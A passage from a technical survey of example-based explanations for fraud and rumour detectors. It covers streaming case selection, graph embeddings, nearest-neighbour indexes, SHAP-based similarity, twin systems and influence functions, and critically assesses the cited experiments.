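For short explanations the saving is modest. The first round still evaluates all 10,000 cases, so the number of evaluations needed to choose five cases falls from 49,990 to 10,004 at best. Schreiber and colleagues also found that maintaining the queue takes time and is hard to divide among processors. Their software therefore starts with ordinary greedy selection and switches to the queue later. For facility location, they found that switching after between 1 and 50 rounds generally works well, so a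 search for five cases might finish before the switch.

### Swapping cases as they arrive

Greedy selection has to store every past case and start again whenever a new one arrives, which is a serious drawback if each evaluation is slow. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network that could take a few seconds per evaluation. At two seconds each, 50,000 evaluations would take almost 28 hours. The selection can also be unstable. Dütting and colleagues constructed a stream in which each new arrival changes the entire greedy selection. In such an extreme case, if a bank stored one more payment, an analyst who reopened an alert would find five different payments beside it.

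Another method keeps a set of $k$ cases and improves it by swapping. The computer goes through the case base several times and swaps some of the chosen cases for the same number of others whenever that would raise the score. Starting from X and Y in the example, it would replace X with Z and reach six points. In other examples, however, swapping can stop before reaching the best score, and Nguyen and colleagues guarantee only half of that score. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) describes a similar method that swaps only when the score would rise by at least a fixed amount, with almost the same guarantee.

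The one-pass version looks at each case only once, when it arrives. If $C$ is the current set of $k$ cases, a new case $s$ replaces an old case $s'$ when

$$\mu\bigl((C\setminus\{s'\})\cup\{s\}\bigr)>\beta\,\mu(C)$$

The factor $\beta$ (beta), which is at least 1, sets how much better the new set must be. A low value allows many small improvements, each of which permanently discards a case, while a higher value makes the old cases harder to replace. The method only needs to store the current set. Nguyen and colleagues state that with $\beta=2$ it reaches at least a quarter of the best score, but only for the modality-based score.

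The rule as printed doesn't achieve this. With $\beta=2$, it accepts a swap only if the swap more than doubles the score of the whole set. Suppose all cases have equal coverage, so their values are proportional to their similarity to the query. The first five payments to arrive each have a similarity of 0.15, and the next five each have 0.85. The starting set scores 0.75. Swapping in one of the better payments would raise this to 1.45, which is less than twice 0.75, so the rule rejects all five and ends with 18% of the best possible score.

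Published versions of the rule are less strict. Dütting and colleagues require a new case to be worth at least twice as much as the one it replaces. In *Online Submodular Maximization with Preemption*, Buchbinder, Feldman and Schwartz (2015) require the total to rise by at least $c/k$ of its current value and prove a guarantee of $c/(c+1)^2$, which is highest at $c=1$, where it equals a quarter. For five cases, $c=1$ corresponds to $\beta=1.2$. Raising $\beta$ to 2 corresponds to $c=5$ and lowers the guarantee to 5/36, or about 14%.

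| Rule for five cases | A new case gets in if | Better payments kept | Share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, $\beta=2$ | the total more than doubles | 0 of 5 | 18% |
| Buchbinder and colleagues, $c=1$ | the total rises by at least a fifth | 4 of 5 | 84% |
| Rule printed by Dütting and colleagues | it is worth at least twice the case it replaces | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Keep the five highest values | it is worth more than the lowest | 5 of 5 | 100% |

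The last row shows a further problem. The guarantee covers only the modality-based score, for which nobody needs a swap rule, since a running list of the $k$ highest values gives the exact best set in one pass and uses no more memory. The scores that penalise similar cases are the ones that need a cleverer method, and Nguyen and colleagues say that they can't give a guarantee for those. (The proof by Buchbinder and colleagues would cover them too if the weight on variety were low enough to keep them monotone.)

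For scores that do qualify, later work has improved on the guarantee of a quarter of the best possible score. Dütting and colleagues show that no analysis can raise the classic swap rule's guarantee, but they give two other rules that reach about 32% and 38% when the set is large. They also prove that no deterministic rule that changes only a limited number of cases per arrival can guarantee more than half. *Data Summarization at Scale* (2018) describes another approach, which never swaps. It adds a case only if the gain is at least $1/(2k)$ of the best possible score, and runs several copies with different guesses at that score. Elenberg and colleagues used an extension of this approach to explain an image classifier's decisions about 10 times faster than LIME, an established explanation method.

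Every one-pass method needs the query in advance, which is a serious limitation for explanations because a bank can't know in January which transfer it will have to explain in March. The current set holds the best cases seen so far for one particular rumour or payment. If the analyst asks about another, the similarities all change, and the system may have thrown away the cases that would now be most useful.

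### One stored explanation per cluster

Nguyen and colleagues propose a cache, a store of answers prepared in advance. The system sorts past rumours into clusters and keeps track of a typical member of each, called its median. It treats each median as a possible query and uses the one-pass rule to maintain an explanation for it. When a user asks about a new rumour, the system can draw on the cases already collected for a similar median.

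The cached cases are chosen for their similarity to the cluster's median rather than to the flagged item. If a held transfer is 0.2 from its median and a stored case is 0.3 from the same median, the transfer and the case can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 apart. The cache therefore works best when clusters are tight.

The medians also have to stay the same. When a median changes, its old candidates no longer suit it, and the system has to choose new ones from the full case base by greedy selection or repeated swapping. The system therefore still has to keep the full case base, so the one-pass rule saves time but little storage. Nguyen and colleagues advise using the rule only while the clusters are stable. Fraud and rumours tend to change most when new schemes appear, which is also when analysts are most likely to want explanations.

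### Replacing graph matching with embeddings

All these methods assume that the similarity of two cases is quick to compute. This is true for payments described by a few numbers, but rumours are networks, and comparing two networks means working out which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. The number of possible pairings grows very rapidly with the size of the networks.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by turning each rumour into an embedding of eight numbers. They do it with a graph neural network, which builds up a list of numbers for every user, tweet, hashtag and link:

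1. Each item starts with a list of its own features, such as a user's number of followers.
2. Each item sends its neighbours a message computed from its current list. The calculation depends on the types of sender and receiver, so a user influences a tweet differently from the way a link does.
3. Each item adds up the messages it receives and combines the total with its own list and the features of its connections, such as the age of a friendship.
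4. After a few rounds, the system averages the lists of all the items in the rumour.

One version of the last step weights each item by its number of connections, so a user with three connections inside the rumour has three times the influence of a user with one. The similarity of two rumours is the cosine similarity of their averages.

Training adjusts the calculations so that nearby items of the same type get similar lists, while unconnected items of different types get dissimilar ones. It does not use the detector's scores or flags.

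Comparing two rumours took a millisecond or less, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than two matching methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Computing the embedding of a new rumour with 32 items took around 20 milliseconds.

The shortcut was compared with three slower measures on pairs of small networks to check that it preserves similarity. One of these, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one network into the other, so similarity scores from a good embedding should have a strong negative correlation with it.

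| Slower measure | Snopes | Anomaly | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest common part | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Common part, taking account of types | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Edit distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.96 |

The edit distance figures look the most impressive, but they come from the easiest test. Nguyen and colleagues paired each network with a copy missing one to seven of its connections, so the two were always nearly identical. The other rows use randomly drawn pairs, which makes them a better guide to how well the embedding compares rumours that arose separately.

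### Searching millions of embeddings

With 10,000 cases and eight numbers each, a computer can compare the query with every case in a fraction of a second. Larger case bases need an index, a structure that lets the search skip most cases. Nguyen and colleagues use a version of the kd-tree, which splits the cases in two by the value of one number, splits each half by another number, and so on. A search goes down the branch where the query belongs and ignores branches too far away. Kd-trees work with straight-line distance, which ranks cases in the same order as cosine similarity if every embedding is first scaled to length 1.

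This works for eight numbers but badly for hundreds, because nearly every branch then lies close to a boundary and the search has to visit much of the tree. *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026) describes HNSW as the most established index for long embeddings and the default in PostgreSQL's vector search and several other databases. HNSW links each case to others nearby. A search moves from case to case, each time to the neighbour closest to the query, and stops when no neighbour is closer than the current case. Other indexes group the cases into clusters and examine only the clusters nearest the query. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 indexes on 19 sets of embeddings, and the top performers were linked graphs and clusters that also compressed the embeddings.

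These searches are approximate, so they sometimes miss a case that belongs among the nearest. Recall is the share of the true nearest cases that a search returns. Engineers usually tune an index until its average recall reaches a target, but individual queries can still have poor recall when the average is high. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three common types of index to an average recall of 0.99. When they searched for the 10 nearest cases, about 6% to 7% of ordinary queries still missed at least one. When they searched for the 100 nearest, between 5% and 19% of queries fell below the target.

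The results got worse as the data changed, as a fraud case base normally does. Loh and Lee replaced data equal to a tenth of one data set's original size, five times in a row, without retuning. The share of queries below the target rose from 11% to 17% for an HNSW index and from 13.5% to 22% for a cluster index. When queries were of a different kind from the data used for tuning, between 51% and nearly all of them fell below the target. Those experiments used text to search for images, and questions to search for documents, so the figures don't apply directly to fraud. But they suggest that an index may do worst when an analyst most needs help, on a payment unlike any the bank has seen.

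Missing a neighbour may matter little when many cases are retrieved, but it can matter more to an analyst who sees only three payments. Dimitropoulos points out that the case returned in place of a missed neighbour is often almost as close to the query. On four collections of images, the share of the 100 retrieved images that belonged to the query's class barely changed as recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. However, two equally close payments can have opposite verdicts, so one substitution among three may replace a confirmed fraud with a false alarm.

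Reliable search is now fast enough to be practical where completeness matters. Loh and Lee propose a method that lets the user set a recall target and a limit on the chance of missing it for any one query. It missed the target 45 times in 4,176,000 trials. It was about 23 times faster than comparing each query with every case, though it took 2.5 times as long per query as a tuned HNSW index.

An index also speeds up greedy selection. If it first returns the 100 cases nearest the query, choosing five of them greedily takes 490 evaluations instead of 49,990. The guarantee is then relative to the best set among those 100, so the list has to be long enough to contain some variety.

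### Tests of the whole system

Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on three real data sets and on simulated rumours. The Snopes set, built around a fact-checking site, has 4,856 labelled stories and 80,421 documents. The Anomaly set has 4 million tweets by 3 million users. The COVID-19 set includes 1.7 million news items from 2019 and 2020.

On an eight-core workstation, producing an explanation took less than a second in every test. The tests covered rumours with 8 to 64 items and explanations with 5 to 25 cases. The one-pass rule with a cache was the fastest, as expected. Nguyen and colleagues padded the rumours with random items to get a fixed size, so the times are more informative than the explanations.

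They tested the selected cases indirectly, by giving them to a second classifier and measuring how well it detected rumours. This classifier was a neural network that compares each input with those cases. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of rumours caught. On simulated rumours, F1 was low with very few cases, rose quickly as more were added and levelled off at about 10 cases. On real data, it took more cases to level off. The cases therefore contain information that helps to recognise rumours, but the test doesn't show whether the original detector used that information.

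The result also conflicts with the aim of keeping explanations short. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users can typically handle 15 cases. An analyst with a queue of alerts will probably read far fewer, and the measured benefit was lowest for sets that small.

Greedy selection achieved the highest utility, the score that the selection methods are designed to maximise, as expected. But with five cases it reached less than 30% of the maximum. This is consistent with the 63% guarantee, which compares greedy selection with the best set of the same size. The maximum here appears to be the highest utility reached by an explanation of any size. Five out of 25 equally valuable cases would have 20% of the total value, so much of the shortfall may come from showing fewer cases.

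A high utility shows that the search worked, but not that similarity and variety were the right things to reward, because the score is built on that assumption. No people took part in any of the experiments, so there is no evidence that a user who saw a set with twice the utility understood the flag any better.

The paper describes its most striking figure, a 16-fold gain in utility, in two ways. The results section reports that on Snopes, the utility of greedy selection was 16 times higher after half the rumours had arrived than at the start. On Anomaly, it grew more than 20-fold. The conclusion calls the 16-fold figure an advantage of up to 16 times over baseline techniques. The experiment supports only the first description. Nearly any method would improve as the case base filled up, because a system that begins with almost no past cases has little to choose from.

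### When the patterns change

New kinds of rumour can make an embedding out of date, because the network that produces it learned from older ones. Retraining at regular intervals may respond too late to a change, and it wastes effort if there hasn't been one. Nguyen and colleagues instead watch for drift, a lasting change in the data.

The system keeps a few reference rumours $r_1,\dots,r_m$, for which it can use the cluster medians, and describes each new rumour $s$ by its distances to them:

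$$\zeta_s=\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(s,r_1),\dots,\mathrm{dist}(s,r_m)\bigr]$$

As long as the same kinds of rumours keep arriving, these distances vary around stable averages. A statistical test called CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the departures from those averages. Chance departures tend to cancel out, but a lasting shift builds up until the sum passes a limit. The system then trains the existing network for a few more rounds, which is quicker than training a new one.

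Updating the network can mean recomputing the embeddings of the stored cases, since embeddings from the old and new versions may not be comparable. At 20 milliseconds each, recomputing 10,000 embeddings takes a little over three minutes, and a million takes about five and a half hours.

To test this, Nguyen and colleagues reordered the rumours so that the pattern of similarity over time was either normal or skewed, and varied how fast the rumours arrived. They used seven cases per explanation and again measured F1 with the second classifier. The table gives the change in F1 compared with an embedding that is never updated, under normal conditions.

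| Order of rumours | Arrival rate | No updates | Updates at fixed intervals | Updates when drift is detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | low | 0% | +45.32% | +67.95% |
| Normal | high | 0% | +45.04% | +67.95% |
| Skewed | low | −23.25% | +33.98% | +61.79% |
| Skewed | high | −23.25% | +22.95% | +61.79% |

Updating on detection did best throughout and was unaffected by the arrival rate. Updating at fixed intervals did worse when skewed data arrived quickly, which makes sense because more rumours then pass between updates. The gains are large partly because the starting point was weak. F1 can't exceed 1, so an improvement of 67.95% means the embedding without updates scored at most about 0.60, or 0.32 if the figures are percentage points.

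The drift test responds only to changes in the rumours, so replacing the detector with one that flags the same cases would not trigger an update.

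## The view that the cases must look alike to the detector

Weerts and colleagues, who built the display for analysts at a Dutch bank, give a simple example of how similar cases can mislead. Suppose a fraud detector is a decision tree that first checks whether the amount is over $10,000. Two payments that are identical except that one is slightly over $10,000 and the other slightly under look almost the same to a person. But they go down different branches, and the detector may apply completely different tests to each from then on. If the larger payment is flagged, the smaller one does little to explain why, and whether it turned out to be fraud is weak evidence about whether the flag is right.

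The proposed remedy is to use the detector to measure similarity. Two cases look alike to a detector if the same features pushed their scores in the same direction by about the same amount. The neighbours can then differ from one detector to another, but whoever computes the distances must be able to run the detector, and the distances go out of date when the bank replaces it.

### Weighting the features that move the score

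The method that Nugent and Cunningham proposed in 2005 treats the detector as a black box and only needs to run it. They demonstrated it on a neural network that predicts the alcohol level in a person's blood from weight, gender, last meal, time spent drinking and units drunk. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the query, changing one feature in each. For a number, add a little random noise. For a category, swap in another value, such as "snack" for "lunch".
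2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the query.
4. Search the real training cases for the nearest neighbour, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient in the linear model.

Each coefficient is a slope, an estimate of how fast the output changes as one feature changes. The third step favours close copies because the slope can differ from place to place. Blood alcohol rises after a drink and later falls, so a straight line fitted to the whole curve could be almost flat even where the curve climbs steeply.

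For a flagged payment, suppose the query is (0.9, 0.5), where the first number again measures how unusual the amount is and the second how new the payee is. The case base contains C1 at (0.6, 0.5) and C2 at (0.9, 0.9). Without weights, C1 is nearest, at a distance of 0.3 against 0.4 for C2. Now suppose that raising the query's first number by 0.05 raises the detector's score by 0.04, while raising the second by 0.05 raises it by only 0.01. The slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. With weights of 4 and 1, the distances become

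$$d(q,C_1)=\sqrt{4\times0.3^2+1\times0^2}=0.6\qquad d(q,C_2)=\sqrt{4\times0^2+1\times0.4^2}=0.4$$

C2 is now the nearest case. Its payee is much newer than the query's, but this detector's score depends mostly on the amount, and the two amounts match.

The weights are local, meaning the method computes them afresh for each query. One of Nugent and Cunningham's examples is a man of 73 kg who had drunk nothing. Only the number of units mattered to the network's prediction, and the system retrieved a man of 69 kg who had also drunk nothing. For a man of 85 kg who had drunk 4.9 units, body weight did matter. The system retrieved a man of 80 kg who had drunk the same amount, and a short text beside the case explained that the retrieved man's lower weight accounted for his higher blood alcohol. Such text answers the complaint that people often can't tell why a system counted two cases as similar.

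Nugent and Cunningham relied on their own judgment that the examples were convincing and did not test them on users. They built the system only to predict quantities and left yes-or-no decisions, such as flags, for later work. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues object in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning* that the method's use of slopes as weights in a similarity measure has no theoretical justification.

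A slope measures how the score responds to small changes in a feature, which can be very different from how much the feature contributed to the score. Suppose the detector uses the amount only in the $10,000 rule. Small changes to a payment of $15,000 leave it above $10,000, so the score doesn't change and the slope is zero. The search then gives the amount no weight and may return a payment of $50 if everything else matches.

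Olsson and colleagues measure how similar two cases are by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. They tried this on more than 1,900 faulty steel plates with seven types of fault. Their system reports each diagnosis with its local accuracy, the share of the most similar past cases that the model classified correctly. Some diagnoses had a high probability but a low local accuracy, a useful warning that the model was overconfident. With only two possible answers, however, the method largely just compares scores. A payment flagged for its amount and one flagged for its payee would count as identical if both scored 0.93.

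### From hidden layers to contributions

Around 1999, two groups independently began pairing neural networks with case retrievers. According to Keane and Kenny's survey of these twin systems, Caruana and colleagues applied their hidden-layer search to a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. (A hidden layer is a set of units between the network's input and its output.) A Korean group that included Shin and Park weighted the input features instead. In one of its schemes, called sensitivity, the computer sets a feature to zero in every training case and averages the resulting changes in the network's output. Features that change the output a lot get large weights. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000), in *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*, used such weights to retrieve the examples that explain a prediction.

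Sensitivity weights are global, so every query gets the same ones. The Korean group later found that local weights worked markedly better. However, it obtained them from a network trained to produce weights rather than predictions, so its method could not explain a network already in use. Nugent and Cunningham's method could explain such a network, although they did not cite the Korean work. Keane and Kenny found 21 different twin systems for neural networks, and fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

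Deep learning, which uses networks with many hidden layers, has renewed interest in those layers. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) uses a method called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. It searches in the same way as Caruana and colleagues but at several layers, and finds the 75 training examples nearest to a new input at each one. It then bases its prediction on the labels of these neighbours instead of the network's usual output. Conformity is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and it is high only if neighbours at most of the layers agree.

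On six text classification tasks, this change altered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Hidden-layer neighbours therefore preserve nearly all the information the network needs to tell the classes apart. But they may also preserve a lot of other information, because a hidden unit can be very active and still have little effect on the output.

Suppose a detector's last hidden layer has two units. The first responds to unusual amounts and connects to the fraud score with strength 2. The second responds to the time of day and connects with strength 0.1. A unit's contribution to the score is its activity multiplied by its connection strength. The table compares two stored payments, P and R, with the query.

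| Payment | Activity | Distance by activity | Contributions | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.8, 0.2) | – | (1.6, 0.02) | – |
| P | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.70 | (1.6, 0.09) | 0.07 |
| R | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.30 | (1.0, 0.02) | 0.60 |

If cases are compared by their activity, R is the query's nearest neighbour because it happened at a similar time of day. If they are compared by their contributions to the score, the nearest neighbour is P, because its amount affected the score in the same way as the query's.

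*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) developed this idea into a method called COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). In a linear model, the contribution of feature $i$ is its value times its weight, $c_i=x_iw_i$. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, so COLE estimates contributions with existing techniques that trace the output back through the network. Of these, DeepLIFT gave the best results. COLE computes contributions separately for the query and for every stored case, whereas Nugent and Cunningham apply the query's weights to all of them.

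Kenny and Keane tested the methods by letting the retrieved cases vote on the answer and counting how often the vote agreed with the network. They used seven data sets made up of ordinary tables, three with more than two possible answers and four with only two. These are the average rates of agreement, where 1 is perfect:

| How the search measures distance | Three or more answers | Two answers | All seven |
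|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values, no weights | 0.863 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Local slopes, in the style of Nugent and Cunningham | 0.898 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
| Global sensitivity, as in the Korean work | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Contributions, estimated with DeepLIFT | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.990 |

Local slopes did slightly worse overall than the older global weights, and contributions did best. The advantage of contributions was greater on images, where a search by contributions agreed with the network 99.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a search by hidden-layer activity. For the largest network, the figures were 98.4% and 70.5%.

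These results exaggerate the advantage. When there were more than two possible answers, Kenny and Keane measured each case's contributions towards whichever answer the network had given for it, so the contributions depended on the answer that the neighbours were supposed to reproduce. The tables with two answers, which are closer to fraud detection, had a single output and so didn't have this problem. The gain there was smaller, from 0.947 to 0.983. Kenny and Keane also removed training cases that the network had misclassified. Leaving them in lowered agreement but did not change the ranking of the methods.

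Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In 2019, Kenny and Keane wrote that the twin-system approach was arguably much closer to justification than to transparency. But in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) treated the better match as credible evidence that the paired system had captured the network's decision-making process. The earlier description is safer, because a system that votes among neighbours could match a detector on 99% of payments even if the detector works in a completely different way.

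The cases can still make an error easier to understand. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest cases were all labelled 0 but looked rather like 6s. A developer who saw them could guess that the network had learned from some badly written zeros.

The method is practical for a single detector. On a laptop, computing contributions took about 40 seconds for 67,557 rows of a table and about 1 hour 50 minutes for 60,000 images. After that, a new query took less than 30 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the query's own contributions. A bank would have to repeat the initial calculation each time it retrained the detector.

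### Distance between SHAP values

Weerts and colleagues measure contributions with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that works for any detector. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the query's score and a baseline, the detector's average score over a sample of cases.

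If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ have the query's values and the others take values from the sample. The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ joins $S$, and the fraction averages this change over every order in which the features could join.

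Suppose the average score is 0.10. The score is 0.50 with only the query's amount filled in, 0.30 with only its payee, and 0.93 with both. The amount adds 0.40 if filled in first and 0.63 if filled in second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.515. The payee adds 0.20 or 0.43, so its value is 0.315. The two values sum to 0.83, the difference between 0.10 and 0.93.

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional feature and passes a million at 20 features. The regulator's tool in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) goes through every set to get exact values. Detectors built from decision trees can use a shortcut called TreeSHAP. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), it has become close to a default choice for explaining one popular type of tree-based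 fraud model. The same paper notes that correlated features can distort SHAP values. The size of a payment and the share of the balance it uses, for example, are often correlated. Any distortion carries over into distances calculated from the values.

Weerts and colleagues compare four distances, all of which have the form

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(z_{aj}-z_{bj})^2}$$

where $z_{aj}$ is a number that describes feature $j$ of case $a$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature:

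- **Feature values:** $z$ contains the features themselves, and every weight is 1.
- **Globally weighted feature values:** the weight of a feature is the average size of its SHAP value across the training data.
- **Locally weighted feature values:** the weight is the size of the feature's SHAP value for the query. This is close to Nugent and Cunningham's approach, with SHAP values in place of slopes.
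- **SHAP values:** $z$ contains the SHAP values, and every weight is 1.

A made-up detector with a $10,000 rule shows how they differ. It starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if the amount is over $10,000 and adds 0.2 if the payee is new. One payment in ten is over $10,000. The query is a payment of $10,500, and the case base contains payments of $9,500 and $14,000, all to new payees. The detector gives the query and the $14,000 payment a score of 0.9, but the $9,500 payment only 0.3. The SHAP value of the amount is 0.54 for the two larger payments and −0.06 for the smaller one. With amounts measured in units of $10,000, the distances are:

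| Distance | Query to $9,500 payment | Query to $14,000 payment | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 0.10 | 0.35 | $9,500 |
| Globally weighted feature values | 0.03 | 0.12 | $9,500 |
| Locally weighted feature values | 0.07 | 0.26 | $9,500 |
| SHAP values | 0.60 | 0.00 | $14,000 |

Only the distance between SHAP values finds the payment that the detector treated like the query. The weighted distances can't, because the payments differ only in amount and no positive weight can make $14,000 closer to $10,500 than $9,500 is. Weighting helps decide which features matter, but it can't show where a rule divides their values.

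In the same example, a payment of $900,000 to a new payee would also be at SHAP distance zero from the query, because this detector treats all amounts above $10,000 alike. A developer might learn from this neighbour that the rule is crude, but an analyst deciding on a $10,500 payment might find the comparison absurd. Weerts and colleagues included the weighted distances partly because cases with similar SHAP values can have quite different features.

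SHAP distance also makes verdicts more important. A case's SHAP values add up to its score minus the baseline, so two cases with nearly equal SHAP values must have nearly equal scores. With 10 features, two cases 0.01 apart can differ in score by at most $\sqrt{10}\times0.01$, or about 0.03. If a payment scored well above the threshold, almost all of its closest neighbours will be flagged too, so only their verdicts can help show whether the flag is right.

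### A simulated analyst

Weerts and colleagues tested the four distances on four data sets. Three were public benchmarks (Adult, Phoneme and Churn), and the fourth contained real transactions from the Dutch bank. For each data set, they trained a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees, and ran it on data it had not seen. They used the cases it flagged as the alerts.

No people took part in this test. A simple formula stood in for the analyst, who would see the $k$ nearest past cases and their verdicts. The formula's confidence that an alert $i$ is right is

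$$c_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j/d_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/d_{ij}}$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if past case $j$ was fraud and 0 if it was genuine, and $d_{ij}$ is its distance from the alert. Close cases count for more. In the held transfer from the beginning, payments A and B were fraud at distances of 0.14 and 0.28, and D was genuine at 0.50. Those three cases would give the simulated analyst a confidence of 0.84, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally.

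Weerts and colleagues then ranked the alerts by this confidence and again by the forest's own confidence, and used mean average precision to compare how well the two rankings put true alerts near the top. They repeated this for different numbers of neighbours between 1 and 500 and averaged the results.

| Data set | Neighbours compared with the forest's own confidence | Distance that found the best neighbours |
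|---|---|---|
| Fraud Detection | mostly better, but needed about 20 neighbours | SHAP values |
| Phoneme | mostly better, but needed about 20 neighbours | SHAP values |
| Churn | mostly better | feature values, or locally weighted feature values |
| Adult | worse on average, better only for a narrow range of $k$ | SHAP values |

Weighting every neighbour equally, regardless of distance, gave the worst results on all four data sets. On the fraud and Phoneme data, retrieving cases by SHAP distance gave top results whichever distance the simulated analyst then used to weight them.

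The results support the idea that a detector tends to make similar mistakes on cases it treats alike. Weerts and colleagues also found that the SHAP values of the bank's transactions fell into relatively few clusters, and that the detector did worse in some groups than in others. But they could not explain why Churn was an exception, and four data sets are too few to show when SHAP distance will work best.

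The simulated analyst is a classifier that uses a weighted nearest-neighbour vote. The experiment therefore shows that one classifier can sometimes rank the alerts better than another, but it provides no evidence about human judgement. A real analyst might misjudge distances, remember only the most striking case or trust the detector regardless of the cases. The simulated analyst also had more information than the forest, because the case base included the test set, whose verdicts the forest had not used in training. This may explain some of the improvement.

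The averages also favour long lists, since 96% of the whole numbers from 1 to 500 are above 20. Showing an analyst only three payments would not have been enough to beat the forest's own confidence on the bank's data. Weerts and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Nugent and Cunningham's suggestion to show only the most similar case.

They draw the neighbours on a scatter plot instead of listing them. Each dot is a case, coloured by its verdict, and the analyst sets the number of dots with a slider. Similar cases lie close together, although a two-dimensional plot can only approximate distances that involve many features. Twenty dots are easy to take in, but the analyst is then mostly estimating the share of nearby cases that were fraud, not comparing individual payments. This is closer to the local accuracy that Olsson and colleagues report than to an explanation by precedent.

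### Four analysts at the bank

Four of the bank's fraud analysts tried a dashboard that showed the detector's confidence, a bar chart of SHAP values and the plot of neighbours. They thought aloud as they used it and then filled in a short questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score for usefulness was 5.64. A second average, 5.96, seems to be for ease of use, although the paper labels it "perceived utility".

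Weerts and colleagues concluded from the analysts' comments that the plot visualized intuitions the analysts already had about which fraud rules to trust. They expect it to help most with alerts about which an analyst has no strong intuition yet. The test did not examine this, had no comparison group without the plot, and did not measure whether the analysts made better decisions. The ratings covered the dashboard as a whole, so they can't be attributed to the neighbours alone, and they don't show whether analysts would prefer neighbours chosen by SHAP distance to ones chosen by feature values. The researchers had added the cases partly because their earlier study suggested that SHAP values alone did not improve decisions.

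*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows how much can depend on the distance. In its experiment, an AI agent took the analyst's place and investigated 60 transactions, using the detector's score, SHAP values, information about connected accounts and the distances to known cases. One transaction had a score of 0.677, and its two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud. The agent judged it genuine because the nearest genuine case was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud at 0.072, but it was a fraud. The agent overruled the detector in eight of the 60 investigations, and each time it gave a smaller distance to the genuine cases as a reason.

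## The view that the cases should be ones the decision came from

On the strictest view of example-based explanation, a case explains a flag only if the flag depended on it. Suppose the bank finished training its detector in January, and payments A and B arrived in March. The detector may treat both just as it treats the held transfer, but it would have flagged the transfer even if nobody had made A and B, so on this view they don't explain the flag.

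A flag can depend on a stored case in two ways. Training sets a detector's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its scores, so a case used in training can affect every later decision. A detector can also look up stored cases when it makes a decision, as a case-based reasoner does. Researchers who accept the causal argument have therefore either traced decisions back to training cases or built classifiers that decide by comparing new cases with stored ones.

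### What tracing can reveal

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what a model would have predicted if a given case had been missing from its training data. To show the value of this question, they introduced a fault into the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. The records included 24 children under ten, and Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. A model trained on these records made wrong predictions about many other children.

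The model's weights did not reveal the fault, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang took one child the model had misclassified and estimated how much each training case had affected that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, so a developer who saw those four records would know where to look for the fault.

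Tracing can also show differences between two models that reach the same decision. Koh and Liang compared a deep network with a simpler model on a photograph of a fish, which both classified correctly. For the simpler model, the influential training images were those with similar pixels, and images of fish mostly helped the classification while those of dogs mostly hurt it. For the deep network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. Similarly, a genuine payment in the training data could be one of the main reasons a model flags another payment as fraud, which an analyst might find baffling.

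The causal argument excludes much of a typical case base. A flagged case that the bank never used in training has no influence on the detector, however closely it resembles the query. The newest frauds are the least likely to qualify, because a case needs a verdict before it can be used in training, and verdicts come late. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, note that their formula still produces a number for a case outside the training data, which estimates the influence the case would have had if training had included it. A screen that listed such a case among the causes of a flag would be wrong.

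### Estimating the effect of removing a case

The direct way to measure a case's effect on a decision is to retrain the detector without that case. Doing this for each of 100,000 training cases, at an hour per retraining, would take more than 11 years. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to machine learning, estimate the result without retraining.

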